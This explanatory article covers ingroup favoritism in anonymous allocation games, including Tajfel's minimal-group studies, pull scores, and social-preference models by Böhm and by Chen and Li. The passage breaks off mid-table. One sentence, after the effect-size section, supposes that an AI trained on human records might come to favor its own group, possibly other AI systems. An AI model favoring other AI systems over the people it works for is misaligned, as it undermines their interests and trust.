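# Ingroup favoritism and parochial altruism in anonymous allocation games

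## The games and what counts as favoring one's group

Ingroup favoritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders in the same situation. Social psychologists and economists study it with small games for money or points, in which participants learn little about the other player except that player's group. The group may be real, such as a nation or a political party, or it may be a minimal group, which an experimenter creates on an arbitrary basis, such as a preference for one painter over another, and whose members never meet and share no history. People tend to favor their own group in both cases. In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) reviewed the experiments and found this pattern across many games and populations, but they regarded its cause as unsettled.

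Everyday helping has many possible motives, and a good game makes the cause easier to identify by ruling some of them out. Everett and colleagues give the example of the Good Samaritan, who may have cared about the wounded man, hoped for a reward, worried about who was watching, or felt bound by a rule that one helps people in need. They sort such motives into preferences (how much a person wants others to do well) and beliefs (what a person expects others to do).

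### Four games

In the **dictator game**, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say. Suppose Anna has $10, gives Ben $3 and keeps $7. A player who cared only about money would give nothing, so something else must explain the $3. Anna doesn't need to guess what Ben will do, because he cannot respond, so Everett and colleagues interpret giving in this game as mainly a matter of preferences. Much the same is true of the psychologist Henri Tajfel's point matrices, in which participants divide points between two other people and never allocate any to themselves.

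In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose at the same time. Say each has $10 and may keep it or send it to the other, and the experimenter doubles any money sent. Each ends with $20 if both send and $10 if both keep. If only Anna sends, she ends with nothing and Ben with $30. Anna is $10 better off keeping her money whatever Ben does, but both do better if both send than if both keep. Sending counts as cooperation, but it is harder to interpret than a dictator's gift, because Anna may send out of goodwill or because she expects Ben to send too and does not want to let him down.

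In the **trust game**, the players move in turn. Anna, the investor, has $10 and sends Ben $6. The experimenter triples it, so Ben receives $18 and decides how much to return. If he returns $8, Anna ends with $12 and Ben with $10. If he returns nothing, she ends with $4 and he has $18. Anna's choice depends heavily on how much she expects Ben to return. Ben moves last and has nothing to predict, so in a game played only once his choice depends mostly on what he wants.

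The **third-party punishment game** adds an observer to the dictator game. Anna has 100 points and gives Ben 10. Carla, who has 50 points and no stake in the split, can spend points to reduce Anna's earnings, and each point she spends takes three from Anna. If Carla spends 10, she ends with 40 points, Anna with 60 and Ben with the same 10. Carla gains nothing by punishing, so a purely selfish observer would never do it. When the players belong to groups, Carla may favor her own group by punishing Anna less if Anna belongs to it, or more if Ben does.

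### What anonymous, one-shot play removes

Experimenters usually run these games anonymously and for a single round. Players know each other only by a code number or group label, and they will not knowingly meet again. A player who helps another therefore cannot expect that person to return the favor later. The player also cannot expect to benefit from a reputation for helping through indirect reciprocity, in which a third person hears about the help and later rewards the helper. In the dictator game, players also do not have to worry about retaliation.

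People give considerably more when the recipient can retaliate. Vyas, Diaz-Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *The ingroup bias in dictator- and ultimatum games*, had 795 people living in eurozone countries divide €10 in the dictator game and in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. Participants gave a partner they knew nothing about €3.51 on average in the dictator game and offered €4.62 in the ultimatum game. Fear of rejection plausibly accounts for about a euro of the larger offer.

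A single anonymous round cannot remove the habits, doubts and preferences that participants bring with them. Everett and colleagues point out that one-shot encounters are rare within real social groups, whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Someone who has spent a lifetime in such groups may treat a fellow member well out of habit, because doing so has usually benefited them, even in a laboratory where it cannot. Participants may also not fully believe the experimenter's assurances. And some people have a preference for returning kindness even when they have nothing to gain.

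The two main explanations of favoritism differ on this remainder. According to social identity theory, people favor their group because membership is part of how they see and value themselves. According to bounded generalized reciprocity, they do so because they expect good treatment from its members and want to keep a good reputation among them. The dictator game excludes such expectations only "in principle", as Everett and colleagues put it.

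An experimenter may tell both players each other's group and make sure each knows that the other knows (common knowledge), or may tell only the person deciding (one-sided knowledge). Under one-sided knowledge, the recipient cannot recognize the giver as a fellow member, so the giver has no reputation to protect. Vyas and colleagues used common knowledge because the reciprocity account requires it. Their dictator game results are therefore compatible with either explanation.

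### A difference, and what to compare it with

Favoritism is a difference between two amounts:

favoritism = what the ingroup member gets − what the outgroup member gets

Favoritism here is the difference between what a person gives to an ingroup member and what they give to an outgroup member, so it doesn't depend on their overall generosity. Someone who gives $5 to each shows no favoritism. Someone who gives $5 to the ingroup member and $4 to the outgroup member shows $1 of favoritism, as does someone who gives $1 to the ingroup member and nothing to the outgroup member.

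Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, note that a fully selfish player gives nothing to anybody in an ordinary dictator game and so looks impartial, even if that player would much rather see the money go to a compatriot than to a foreigner. They therefore fixed the decider's own payment and had the decider divide money between one ingroup member and one outgroup member. Because the decider could not gain from the division, it could reveal any preference between the groups.

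A second problem is that the difference alone doesn't show whether people are favoring the ingroup or penalizing the outgroup. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a partner who has no group label. Suppose people in one $10 dictator game give $5 to the ingroup and $4 to the outgroup, while people in another give $4 and $3. The gap is $1 in both. If an unlabeled partner gets $4 in both games, the first gap looks like a bonus for the ingroup, which gets $1 more than the unlabeled partner while the outgroup gets the same. The second looks like a penalty for the outgroup, which gets $1 less than the unlabeled partner while the ingroup gets the same.

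Vyas and colleagues included such a partner for this reason. They sorted participants into two groups by their preferences among pairs of paintings, and each participant then played with a member of the same group, a member of the other group and a person of unknown group. The average gifts in the dictator game were:

| Partner | Average gift out of €10 |
| --- | --- |
| Own group | €3.96 |
| Other group | €3.48 |
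| Unknown group | €3.51 |

About 45 cents of the 48-cent gap is extra giving to the ingroup. The remaining 3 cents is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also rated how close they felt to each partner, and they felt no closer to the unknown person than to the member of the other group.

This is decent evidence that people give a bonus to the ingroup rather than penalize the outgroup, but a partner whose group is unknown is not a perfectly neutral baseline. The unknown partner in this experiment must have belonged to one group or the other. If participants had considered both equally likely, they should have given about €3.72, halfway between what they gave the ingroup and the outgroup. Instead, they gave roughly what they gave the outgroup. Perhaps the bonus only appears when membership is certain, or perhaps people treat anyone whose group they don't know as outgroup. The unknown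 partners also did not know the giver's group, so the comparison changes both what the giver knows and what the partner knows.

Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) reached a broadly similar conclusion in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, that people were more motivated to trust and cooperate with their own group than to harm the other group.

### Two senses of "parochial altruism"

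Researchers often call this behavior parochial altruism, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. Everett and colleagues use it as another name for ingroup favoritism. In this broad sense, a parochial altruist is someone who gives something up to help members of their own group in particular, or who enforces rules of decent conduct more readily on their behalf. The person need not wish outsiders ill.

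The strict sense of parochial altruism comes from Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. They define altruism as benefiting fellow group members at a cost to oneself and parochialism as hostility toward people outside the group. A parochial altruist has both traits. Each trait on its own leaves its bearer worse off, so Choi and Bowles asked how the combination could evolve. In their computer simulations of early human populations, neither trait could become established alone, but the two could evolve together because groups with many parochial altruists won wars against groups with few. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, called the evidence for the model's assumptions mixed. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the model implausible as an account of genetic evolution, though it may still describe how preferences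 shift within a lifetime or over a few generations.

Aaldering and Böhm (2020), in *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*, call the wide and strict versions weak and strong parochialism, and they built a game to separate them. Players belong to groups of four, and each has ten units to keep or to contribute in any of three ways. One contributed unit has these effects:

| Option | Each ingroup member, contributor included | Each outgroup member |
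| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal cooperation | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Weak parochialism | +0.5 | 0 |
| Strong parochialism | +0.5 | −0.25 |

A unit the player keeps is worth 1 to that player and nothing to anyone else. The weak and strong options cost the contributor the same and help the ingroup by the same amount. Choosing the strong option therefore makes sense only for someone who wants the outgroup to lose, or at least wants to be further ahead of it.

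When American Democrats and Republicans played this game online, they put roughly 3.3 of their ten units into universal cooperation, 2.5 into the weak option and 1.2 into the strong one, and kept the remaining 3. So some people will give up units to hurt a rival political group even when they could help their own side just as much without doing so, but players put more into the options that hurt nobody. Only 62 people played this version, though a second experiment with 94 players had similar results.

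Böhm and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let a person's satisfaction with an outcome be

u = x + α·x_i + γ·x_o

where x is the person's own payment, x_i is what an ingroup member gets and x_o is what an outgroup member gets. The weights α and γ stand for how much the person cares about each. Ingroup favoritism means only that γ is smaller than α. Take someone with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. This person would give up $1 if it brought an ingroup member more than $2, and would do the same for an outgroup member if it brought more than about $3.33. That is favoritism, together with real goodwill toward outsiders. With γ = 0 the person is indifferent to outsiders. Only when γ drops below zero is there hostility: at γ = −0.2, the person would pay $1 to make an outsider lose anything over $5.

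Across five studies, Böhm and colleagues collected 2,156 pairs of measurements. Each pair measured how a person weighs themselves against an ingroup member and how they weigh an ingroup member against an outgroup member. About 51% of the pairs fell into the two main categories of people who treated the groups alike, and 43% into the two main categories of weak parochialism. All other combinations, including strong parochialism, made up the remaining 6% or so, even though the samples included fans of two fiercely rival German football clubs and people recently exposed to violent conflict.

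"Parochial altruism" is used so broadly that the same experiment can be cited for different senses of the term. Choi and Bowles count the participants in a punishment experiment in Papua New Guinea as examples of parochial altruism in their strict sense, while Aaldering and Böhm cite that experiment for the weak sense.

### How large is a difference?

A gap of 48 cents is hard to compare with a gap of 6 points in some other game. Researchers therefore convert gaps to a common scale, the effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average). In the dictator game of Vyas and colleagues, the standard deviation was about €1.76, so

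d = (3.96 − 3.48) / 1.76 ≈ 0.27

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A d of 0.27 means that the amounts given to ingroup and outgroup members overlap heavily. If gifts followed a bell curve, which they do only roughly, a randomly chosen gift to an ingroup member would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outgroup member about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if group membership made no difference.

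The value of d also depends on which standard deviation is used. Each of these participants gave to both groups, so one can divide by the spread of the differences between each person's two gifts instead of the spread of the gifts themselves. People who gave a lot to one group tended to give a lot to the other, so the differences vary less than the gifts, and d rises to about 0.34 on the same data. Even a gap of a few cents would produce a large d if everyone gave almost the same amount.

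An AI system trained on records of human behavior might also learn to favor its own group. It is unclear whether that group would be other AI systems, the people it works for, or the humans whose behavior it learned from.

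## Tajfel's schoolboys: dividing points between arbitrary groups

Before Tajfel, psychologists had a simple and well-supported theory that groups become hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have. Muzafer Sherif had tested this theory, known as realistic group conflict theory, at boys' holiday camps, where the organizers split the boys into two groups and ran a competition that one group had to lose. Friendships from the first days of camp broke up easily once the friends were on opposing sides. But Tajfel and Turner argued in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979) that a conflict of interests may be enough to set groups against each other without being necessary.

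Sherif's boys lived with their groups and had something to win. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, removed both conditions to see whether any favoritism remained.

### The boys and their groups

Tajfel presented the experiments to a general audience in a 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) published the full report as *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*.

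The first experiment involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15, according to *Henri Tajfel, experiments* on the website Age of the Sage. They were in the same year and house at the same school, so they already knew each other to some extent. In groups of eight, the boys estimated how many dots they had seen on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". They assigned these labels at random and only pretended to use the boys' estimates, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*.

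A further experiment involved 48 boys of the same age, in three sets of 16, according to Neeson's revision note *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*. The boys looked at slides of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and said which they preferred, but the experimenters again assigned them at random to a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group".

Each boy then worked alone in a cubicle (Age of the Sage, *social identity theory, henri tajfel, john turner*). He had a booklet of matrices, each listing fixed ways to divide points between two other boys, never himself. He knew the recipients only by code number and group, for example member 51 of one group and member 33 of the other. No boy knew which of his schoolmates were in which group, so he could not favor a friend. Both recipients might be from his own group, both from the other group, or one from each. According to Lumen Learning's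 textbook account, the boys understood that the points would determine how much each of them was paid for taking part.

A boy could not directly earn anything by favoring his group. But his payment depended on what the other boys wrote in their booklets, so the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi later argued that boys favored their group because they expected its members to do the same.

In the first series of experiments, the boys favored their own group when distributing both rewards and penalties. The second series was designed to find out what the boys were trying to achieve.

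### One matrix, and how to score it

Suppose a boy must choose one column from a matrix of thirteen, which runs from 7 points for the ingroup member and 1 for the outgroup member to 19 for the ingroup member and 25 for the outgroup member. With each step the ingroup member gains 1 point and the outgroup member gains 2. Some of the thirteen options are:

| Ingroup / outgroup | Total for the pair | Ingroup's lead |
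| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 / 1 | 8 | +6 |
| 9 / 5 | 14 | +4 |
| 11 / 9 | 20 | +2 |
| 12 / 11 | 23 | +1 |
| 13 / 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 16 / 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 19 / 25 | 44 | −6 |

A boy should choose 19/25 if he wants as much as possible for his own group, or if he wants to get as much as possible out of the experimenters regardless of who receives it. A boy who wants equal shares should choose 13/13. Only a boy who wants his group to be as far ahead as possible has a reason to choose 7/1, which gives his fellow member 12 fewer points than 19/25.

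Researchers call these aims maximum ingroup profit, maximum joint profit, parity (or fairness) and maximum difference. A single choice rarely shows which aim a boy has. A boy who picks 12/11 might care mostly about equal shares and a little about being ahead, or he might be compromising between 7/1 and 19/25.

The solution is to give each participant the same matrix twice, with the groups swapped the second time. In the swapped version the ingroup member gets the larger numbers, so the far end now gives 25 to the ingroup member and 19 to the outgroup member. That option is best for the ingroup, best for the pair, and also puts the ingroup furthest ahead. A wish to be ahead therefore draws a participant away from the high-paying end in the first version and toward it in the second. The **pull score** is the difference between the two choices, counted in steps from the high-paying end:

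| What the participant wants | Steps, first version | Steps, swapped version | Pull of maximum difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most for the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most for the ingroup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest ingroup lead | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A mixture | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The subtraction cancels out the effect of fairness, because someone who wants equal shares picks 13/13 both times. The participant in the last row gave the ingroup 12 points and the outgroup 11 in the first version, and 21 and 17 in the second. These choices are 5 steps apart out of a possible 12, which reflects the participant's wish for the ingroup to have a lead.

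Other pairs of matrices isolate other motives. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* used three pairs, one of which sets ingroup favoritism (ingroup profit and maximum difference together) against joint profit. A matrix running from 19/1 to 7/25 would do this, since the first option is best for the ingroup and the second gives the two recipients 12 more points in total. A third pair sets favoritism against parity. Researchers have recently given similar matrices to language models too.

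### Where the boys' choices fell

Tajfel and colleagues found that joint profit had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. Profit for their own group did have an effect, but maximum difference had the clearest one, even where it meant giving up points their own group could have had. Tajfel and Turner report the same order of importance across several later experiments, and add that fairness also influenced the choices. In the matrix above, then, fairness was a reason to choose near 13/13 and the wish for a lead was a reason to go past it toward 7/1, although the other end paid more.

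This looks much nastier than the small ingroup bonus that Vyas and colleagues found. In the formula from Böhm and colleagues, one step toward 7/1 changes the boy's satisfaction by −α − 2γ, where α and γ are the weights he puts on the ingroup and outgroup members' points. His own payment does not change, so the step is attractive only if γ is less than −α/2. A boy with α = 0.5 would need a γ below −0.25, which means he would have to want the outgroup member to get fewer points. Böhm and colleagues found very few people like that.

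One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that the formula omits how the groups' amounts compare. It counts only what each group gets, so it predicts that people choose one end of the matrix or the other unless they are exactly indifferent. A boy who chooses 12/11 may bear the other group no ill will and simply dislike seeing his own group get less than the other. The matrix makes that comparison hard to miss, because the two numbers appear one above the other and nothing else distinguishes the recipients.

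Even so, dislike of coming second cannot fully explain the boys' choices. When both recipients belonged to the outgroup, the boys' own group could not fall behind, and a generous choice would have taken nothing from it. The boys still chose options further from the maximum joint payoff than they did for two ingroup members. There were no unlabeled recipients for comparison, so this difference could reflect either favoring the ingroup or penalizing the outgroup.

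### Groups drawn openly at random

A boy in the Klee group believed that his fellow members liked the same paintings as he did. People tend to like those who resemble them, so he may have favored the other members for their similar taste rather than their shared group. Michael Billig and Tajfel tested this in 1973 by telling participants that chance had decided the groups. Tajfel and Turner report that participants still favored their own group. The experiment also tested similarity by itself, where participants knew who was like them but were not divided into groups. Random groups produced more discrimination than similarity without groups.

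Billig and Tajfel concluded that much of the effect came from the word "group" itself. In a passage that Ramsey quotes in the slides *Group bias and discrimination*, they wrote that participants came to see the situation quite differently "just by inserting the word 'group' into the experimental instructions". This supports Tajfel's view that being placed in a category is enough to produce favoritism, but it is also what one would expect if participants took the word as a hint.

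### Social identity theory

In their 1971 paper, Tajfel and colleagues attributed the results to a "generic" norm. They proposed that people in some societies learn that they are supposed to favor their own side, and apply this rule wherever they see sides. By 1979, Tajfel and John Turner had developed a more ambitious explanation, social identity theory. Hornsey (2008) finds it paradoxical that a theory that puts so much weight on social context came out of an experiment that had removed it.

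Tajfel and Turner assume in their theory that people want to think well of themselves. Part of a person's self-image, which they call social identity, comes from the groups the person belongs to. Prestige has no absolute scale, so whether a group is something to be proud of depends on how it compares with other groups. People therefore have a reason to make their own group come out ahead of another on whatever dimension is available.

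In the Bristol experiments, the boys could compare the groups only by money. They had no interest in whether member 51 had more to spend, but they could put the Klee group ahead of the Kandinsky group by giving it more. A large payment to their own group did not achieve this if the other group received a larger one. The theory thus explains the preference for maximum difference, which a simple wish to enrich one's group cannot explain.

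Tajfel and Turner list three conditions for this kind of competition. People must see their group membership as part of who they are; being labeled members by others is not enough. The situation must allow them to compare the groups on something that matters to them. The other group must also be a relevant comparison, which often means it is similar or nearby. The theory therefore predicts that people will favor their own group more when the comparison matters more to them and when the outgroup is more comparable.

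Turner tested these predictions with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed an issue in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and another group's. They believed the discussion measured verbal intelligence. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence important to them, favored their own group's work more than science students did, as the theory predicts. When Turner told participants that arts students were definitely superior, groups showed more bias against similar outgroups than dissimilar ones. When he left the ranking open, they showed no more bias against similar outgroups, and sometimes less. Tajfel and Turner call the data "relatively complex" and claim support for only some of their expectations, which seems right.

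The theory also differs from realistic conflict theory in what it predicts about losers. They should resent the winners if groups fight only over rewards, but they may accept that the winners deserve their position if the contest settles which group is better and they accept it as fair. Tajfel and Turner cite several experiments in which losing groups raised their opinion of the winners, and older research in which members of subordinate minorities rated the dominant group favorably and their own group poorly. These findings are hard to explain by competition for resources alone. However, they concern groups with real histories, so they do little to explain why boys favored a Klee group that had existed for a few minutes.

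### Did the boys guess what was expected?

In 1974, the psychologists Harold Gerard and Michael Hoyt objected that the boys might reasonably have thought they were supposed to use the groups when dividing the points. A boy would learn that he was in the Klee group, for example, and then open a booklet in which the recipients differed only in their group. In their view, the boys were being cooperative participants, and the experiment is weak evidence of how they would treat anyone outside it.

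Tajfel and Turner reply that an experiment on the effect of group membership has to mention groups somehow. They also cite interviews after the sessions, in which participants did not agree on any "obvious" way to behave. Only a tiny minority had some idea of the hypothesis, and they sometimes acted against it.

Their more interesting argument is that even if the boys took the word "group" as a hint, they still had to decide how to treat the two groups. They could have decided to be fair to both, or to cooperate across groups to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. Instead they decided to put their own group ahead. Anyone who explains the result by expectations must then explain why such a faint hint produces competition so much more easily than any other behavior, which is close to the question the experiment began with.

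The argument is good, but it shows only that the boys associated groups with competition. Tajfel and Turner needed to show that the boys competed to feel better about themselves. A boy who had learned from school sports to back his own side would behave the same way, and that is the norm explanation of 1971, which social identity theory was meant to improve on. The interviews help somewhat, although people can't always report why they did something.

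*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of famous experiments in social psychology, accepts that the Bristol effect is real in its setting but disputes how textbooks interpret it. Outside the laboratory, people who divide money usually know who worked harder, who needs it more or who helped them last time. Tajfel's participants had none of this information and had to choose from matrices that highlight the contrast between groups. The experiment shows that a bare category can influence people when they know nothing else about the recipients, but not how much it influences them when they know more.

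### Fairness, money and harm

Pull scores for maximum difference are designed to cancel out fairness, which makes it easy to overlook. An average pull of 5 out of 12 could mean that everyone moderately favors their own group, or that five people in twelve favor it to the extreme while the other seven split the points evenly. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* used simpler matrices with only three options: one that put the ingroup ahead, one that treated both recipients equally and one that maximized the overall outcome. Participants chose on grounds of equality more often than they maximized the overall outcome. This fits the Bristol boys' weak preference for maximum joint profit. Many people are apparently willing to leave money with the experimenter to treat two strangers equally.

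The boys' points were worth only a little money, but raising the stakes in later experiments did not eliminate the favoritism, at least at the level of payments to children. Turner had participants divide either points or money between themselves and one other person. They kept relatively less for themselves when that person belonged to their own minimal group than when the person belonged to the other group, whether they were dividing points or money. Turner and Rupert Brown also had children decide how to distribute payments for taking part, after checking that the amounts were significant to the children. Members of a group shared its payment equally, so a child who sacrificed group profit for a larger lead lost money personally. Maximum difference was still the strongest influence on their choices. Tajfel and Turner add that with high rewards the children discriminated more against an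 outgroup that was relevant for comparison than against an irrelevant one, while with low rewards they discriminated more against the irrelevant one.

The social psychologist Amélie Mummendey and her colleagues questioned whether people who give less to outsiders would also hurt them more. Researchers now use the term positive-negative asymmetry for the proposed tendency to discriminate more when handing out benefits such as money than when handing out harms such as fines. If the asymmetry is real, the Bristol results are poor evidence about how people distribute harm, but the evidence for it is mixed. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton, covering more than four decades of minimal-group studies, in which a few studies confirmed the asymmetry and others did not find it. The Bristol boys favored their own group with penalties as well as rewards. So favoritism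 may well weaken when harm is at stake, but it would be too strong to say that it disappears.

### Are groups needed at all?

Two people put in the same group by a coin toss still have the result of the toss in common. Random assignment had therefore removed only similar taste as an explanation, although Billig and Tajfel thought it had removed similarity altogether. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, asked whether such a trivial similarity would be enough to make people divide resources unequally without any groups.

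They ran seven preregistered experiments (with plans publicly fixed in advance) with more than 1,400 people. In the first four, participants made the usual estimate, chose a painting or received the result of a coin flip. They then used Tajfel's matrices to divide money between a person whose result matched theirs and one whose result did not. The instructions never mentioned groups. Participants still favored the person who matched, even when the match was only a coin flip. According to Ramsey, one of these experiments compared this version with the classic group version, using 238 people for each, and the results were qualitatively similar.

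The last three experiments, with 75 people each, no longer used the matrices. Participants saw whether another person's result matched their own and decided how much money to award that person. They gave 43.1% more to people whose results matched than to people whose results differed. Deschrijver and Ramsey suggest that noticing a mismatch with another person is mildly unpleasant, as conflicting information is in other psychological tasks, and that people give less as a result.

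This is a serious problem for the claim that favoritism in minimal groups must come from social identity. It is also hard to reconcile with the 1973 experiment, in which groups mattered more than similarity. A defender of the theory could reply that participants may form the categories on their own, so that a person who got heads starts to think of "us heads" without anyone saying "group". That is possible, but Tajfel and Turner required that people identify with their group and see themselves as members of it, and it is hard to believe that many people identify with a coin flip. The study is a weaker answer to Gerard and Hoyt, since participants who know only one fact about each recipient may still think they are supposed to use it. Ramsey claims only that experimenters need to separate the effect of groups from that of sameness between individuals, not that groups are unimportant.

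### Beyond Bristol

Most minimal-group experiments have studied students in Europe and North America, so it is unclear how much the effect depends on upbringing. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, a 2014 comparison by Falk and colleagues found more ingroup bias among Americans than among Japanese.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested 1,850 people and used their webcams to track which information they looked at before deciding. Participants favored their minimal group in all 20 countries, but they discriminated more in societies where life is more uncertain, for instance because government is less effective. Tajfel's result is therefore unlikely to be specific to English schoolboys. The variation between countries is compatible with both a learned norm and the view that people rely more on their group when they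 cannot rely on institutions.

In *PSA008*, the Psychological Science Accelerator proposes a much larger test, with more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. It will compare bias toward a minimal group with bias toward a first cousin and a fellow citizen, to test whether people who favor an arbitrary group in the laboratory are also the ones who favor their family and country.

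## Chen and Li: generosity, envy and punishment in arbitrary groups paid in money

Favoring a fellow member cost the boys in Bristol nothing directly, and most minimal-group research in psychology followed the same design. The economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li wanted to know whether people still favor an arbitrary group when doing so costs them money, and whether group membership changes how they respond to being treated well or badly. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2008), they had participants play 24 different two-person games for real money. The American Economic Review published the paper in 2009.

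### Four stages

In the main version, which Chen and Li call the Original treatment, participants looked at five pairs of paintings, each with one by Klee and one by Kandinsky, and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Chen and Li then put them into a Klee group or a Kandinsky group. Unlike Tajfel, they based the groups on participants' real preferences and deceived nobody.

In the second stage, participants guessed which of the two artists had made each of two more paintings and earned 100 tokens for each correct answer. Members of the same group could use a chat program to ask each other for help or offer it. In the third stage, each participant divided tokens between two other people, much as Tajfel's boys had done. Finally, the participants played the two-person games, in which their choices affected their own earnings.

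A control group played only the games, without belonging to any group. Four further treatments left out or changed parts of the procedure:

| Treatment | How groups were formed | Chat | Dividing tokens between others | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No groups | No | No | 134 |
| Original | Paintings | Yes | Yes | 240 |
| NoChat | Paintings | No | Yes | 64 |
| NoHelp | Paintings | No | No | 32 |
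| RandomWithin | Random draw | Yes | Yes | 32 |
| RandomBetween | Random draw | Yes | Yes | 64 |

In most treatments, participants made each decision twice, once for an ingroup partner and once for an outgroup partner. This might suggest to them that they should treat the two differently, so in the RandomBetween treatment each participant made decisions for only one kind of partner.

### A weight that depends on who is ahead

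Chen and Li took a model of social preferences from the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin and added group membership to it. Suppose Ben is choosing how much he and Anna will get. His satisfaction with an outcome is

u = w × (Anna's payment) + (1 − w) × (Ben's payment)

The weight w depends on which of them gets more. If Ben gets more, w = ρ, which Chen and Li call charity. If Ben gets less, w = σ. A negative σ means that Ben would like Anna to have less, which they call envy. If both get the same, w makes no difference.

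Each weight shifts when Anna belongs to Ben's group. Charity becomes ρ(1 + a) and envy becomes σ(1 + b), where a and b measure the effect of sharing a group. Chen and Li estimated these weights from the participants' choices:

| Partner | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingroup | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| Outgroup | 0.323 | −0.112 |
| No groups (control) | 0.427 | −0.049 |

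The estimates of a and b are 0.467 and −0.931, so participants showed 47% more charity and 93% less envy toward ingroup members. The percentage for envy is larger mainly because there was little envy to begin with. In absolute terms, charity changed more (by 0.151) than envy did (by 0.104).

These weights imply that when Ben is ahead, he values an extra token for an outgroup member at about half a token of his own (0.323 / 0.677 ≈ 0.48), and one for an ingroup member at about nine-tenths. When he is behind, he would give up one token to make an outgroup member lose about ten, but almost nothing to make an ingroup member lose tokens.

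So a person can want an outsider to gain when they are ahead of the outsider, but to lose when they are behind. The formula from Böhm and colleagues cannot represent this because it has a single weight for outsiders.

### One choice, worked through

In one of the dictator games, Ben chooses between these two outcomes:

| Option | Anna gets | Ben gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 300 | 600 |
| Right | 700 | 500 |

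Choosing Right costs Ben 100 tokens and gives Anna 400 more, but it also puts her ahead of him. If Anna is in Ben's group, the estimates give

Left: 0.474 × 300 + 0.526 × 600 ≈ 458

Right: −0.008 × 700 + 1.008 × 500 ≈ 498

Ben prefers Right. If Anna is in the other group, they give

Left: 0.323 × 300 + 0.677 × 600 ≈ 503

Right: −0.112 × 700 + 1.112 × 500 ≈ 478

Now Ben prefers Left. With these weights, he would pay up to about 140 tokens to raise Anna's payoff from 300 to 700 if she were in his group, and up to about 77 if she were not. The actual cost is 100, so he would pay it only for an ingroup member.

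The participants were less generous than this calculation suggests. Only 32% chose Right for an ingroup member, and 14% for an outgroup member. The share was more than twice as high for ingroup members, as one would expect from the model, but most people chose Left in both cases. The weights are averages fitted to many different games, and in this game they overstate how much people would give up.

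A minority of deciders may produce most of the average effect. In each of the five dictator games, only 24% to 29% chose differently for ingroup and outgroup partners. Some of the others may have cared more about their own group, but not enough to change their choice between the two options. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, argue that bias may depend more on individual tendencies to favor groups than on the history or nature of the groups.

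### Rewarding a kind partner

In the other 19 games, Anna moves first. She can end the game with a fixed payment for each player, or she can let Ben choose between two outcomes. In some games, letting Ben choose is generous, because Anna gives up a sure payment and ending the game would have left him with little or nothing. Chen and Li found that participants were 19 percentage points more likely to reward such behavior when it came from an ingroup member, which is a considerably larger increase as a proportion.

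Chen and Li interpret this as stronger reciprocity within the group. Their own data support a simpler reading. Ben's final choice in five of these games is identical to his choice in the five dictator games, where Anna has done nothing at all. The percentages of participants who chose the outcome that was better for Anna were:

| Ben's options (Anna's payment / Ben's payment) | Anna did nothing: ingroup | Anna did nothing: outgroup | Anna was generous: ingroup | Anna was generous: outgroup |
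| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400/400 or 750/400 | 70% | 55% | 74% | 53% |
| 400/400 or 750/375 | 33% | 27% | 33% | 20% |
| 300/600 or 700/500 | 32% | 14% | 44% | 27% |
| 200/700 or 600/600 | 66% | 38% | 65% | 42% |
| 0/800 or 400/400 | 44% | 23% | 54% | 41% |

The average gap between ingroup and outgroup is about 18 percentage points when Anna did nothing and about 17 when she was generous. Participants helped ingroup members more whether or not those members had been generous. These averages show no sign of a difference in reciprocity, but each percentage is based on only a few dozen decisions, so a modest difference could still exist.

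In the first row, Ben gets 400 tokens whether or not he helps Anna. When she had done nothing, 45% of participants still refused an outgroup member the extra 350 tokens, and 30% refused an ingroup member. Some may have wanted equal payments of 400 each.

### Punishment by the person who was wronged

In several other games, Anna can treat Ben badly and he can pay to punish her, so the punisher is the victim rather than an observer. Chen and Li found that participants were 13 percentage points less likely to punish an ingroup member for misbehavior than an outgroup member.

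Four of the games differ only in what punishment costs. Anna could give both players 750 tokens, but instead she lets Ben choose between an outcome of 800 for her and 200 for him and an outcome in which she gets nothing. The percentages of participants who chose to leave her with nothing were:

| Cost to Ben | Ingroup | Outgroup | No groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 tokens | 5% | 14% | 9% |
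| 150 tokens | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| 100 tokens | 9% | 28% | 22% |
| 50 tokens | 19% | 33% | 9% |

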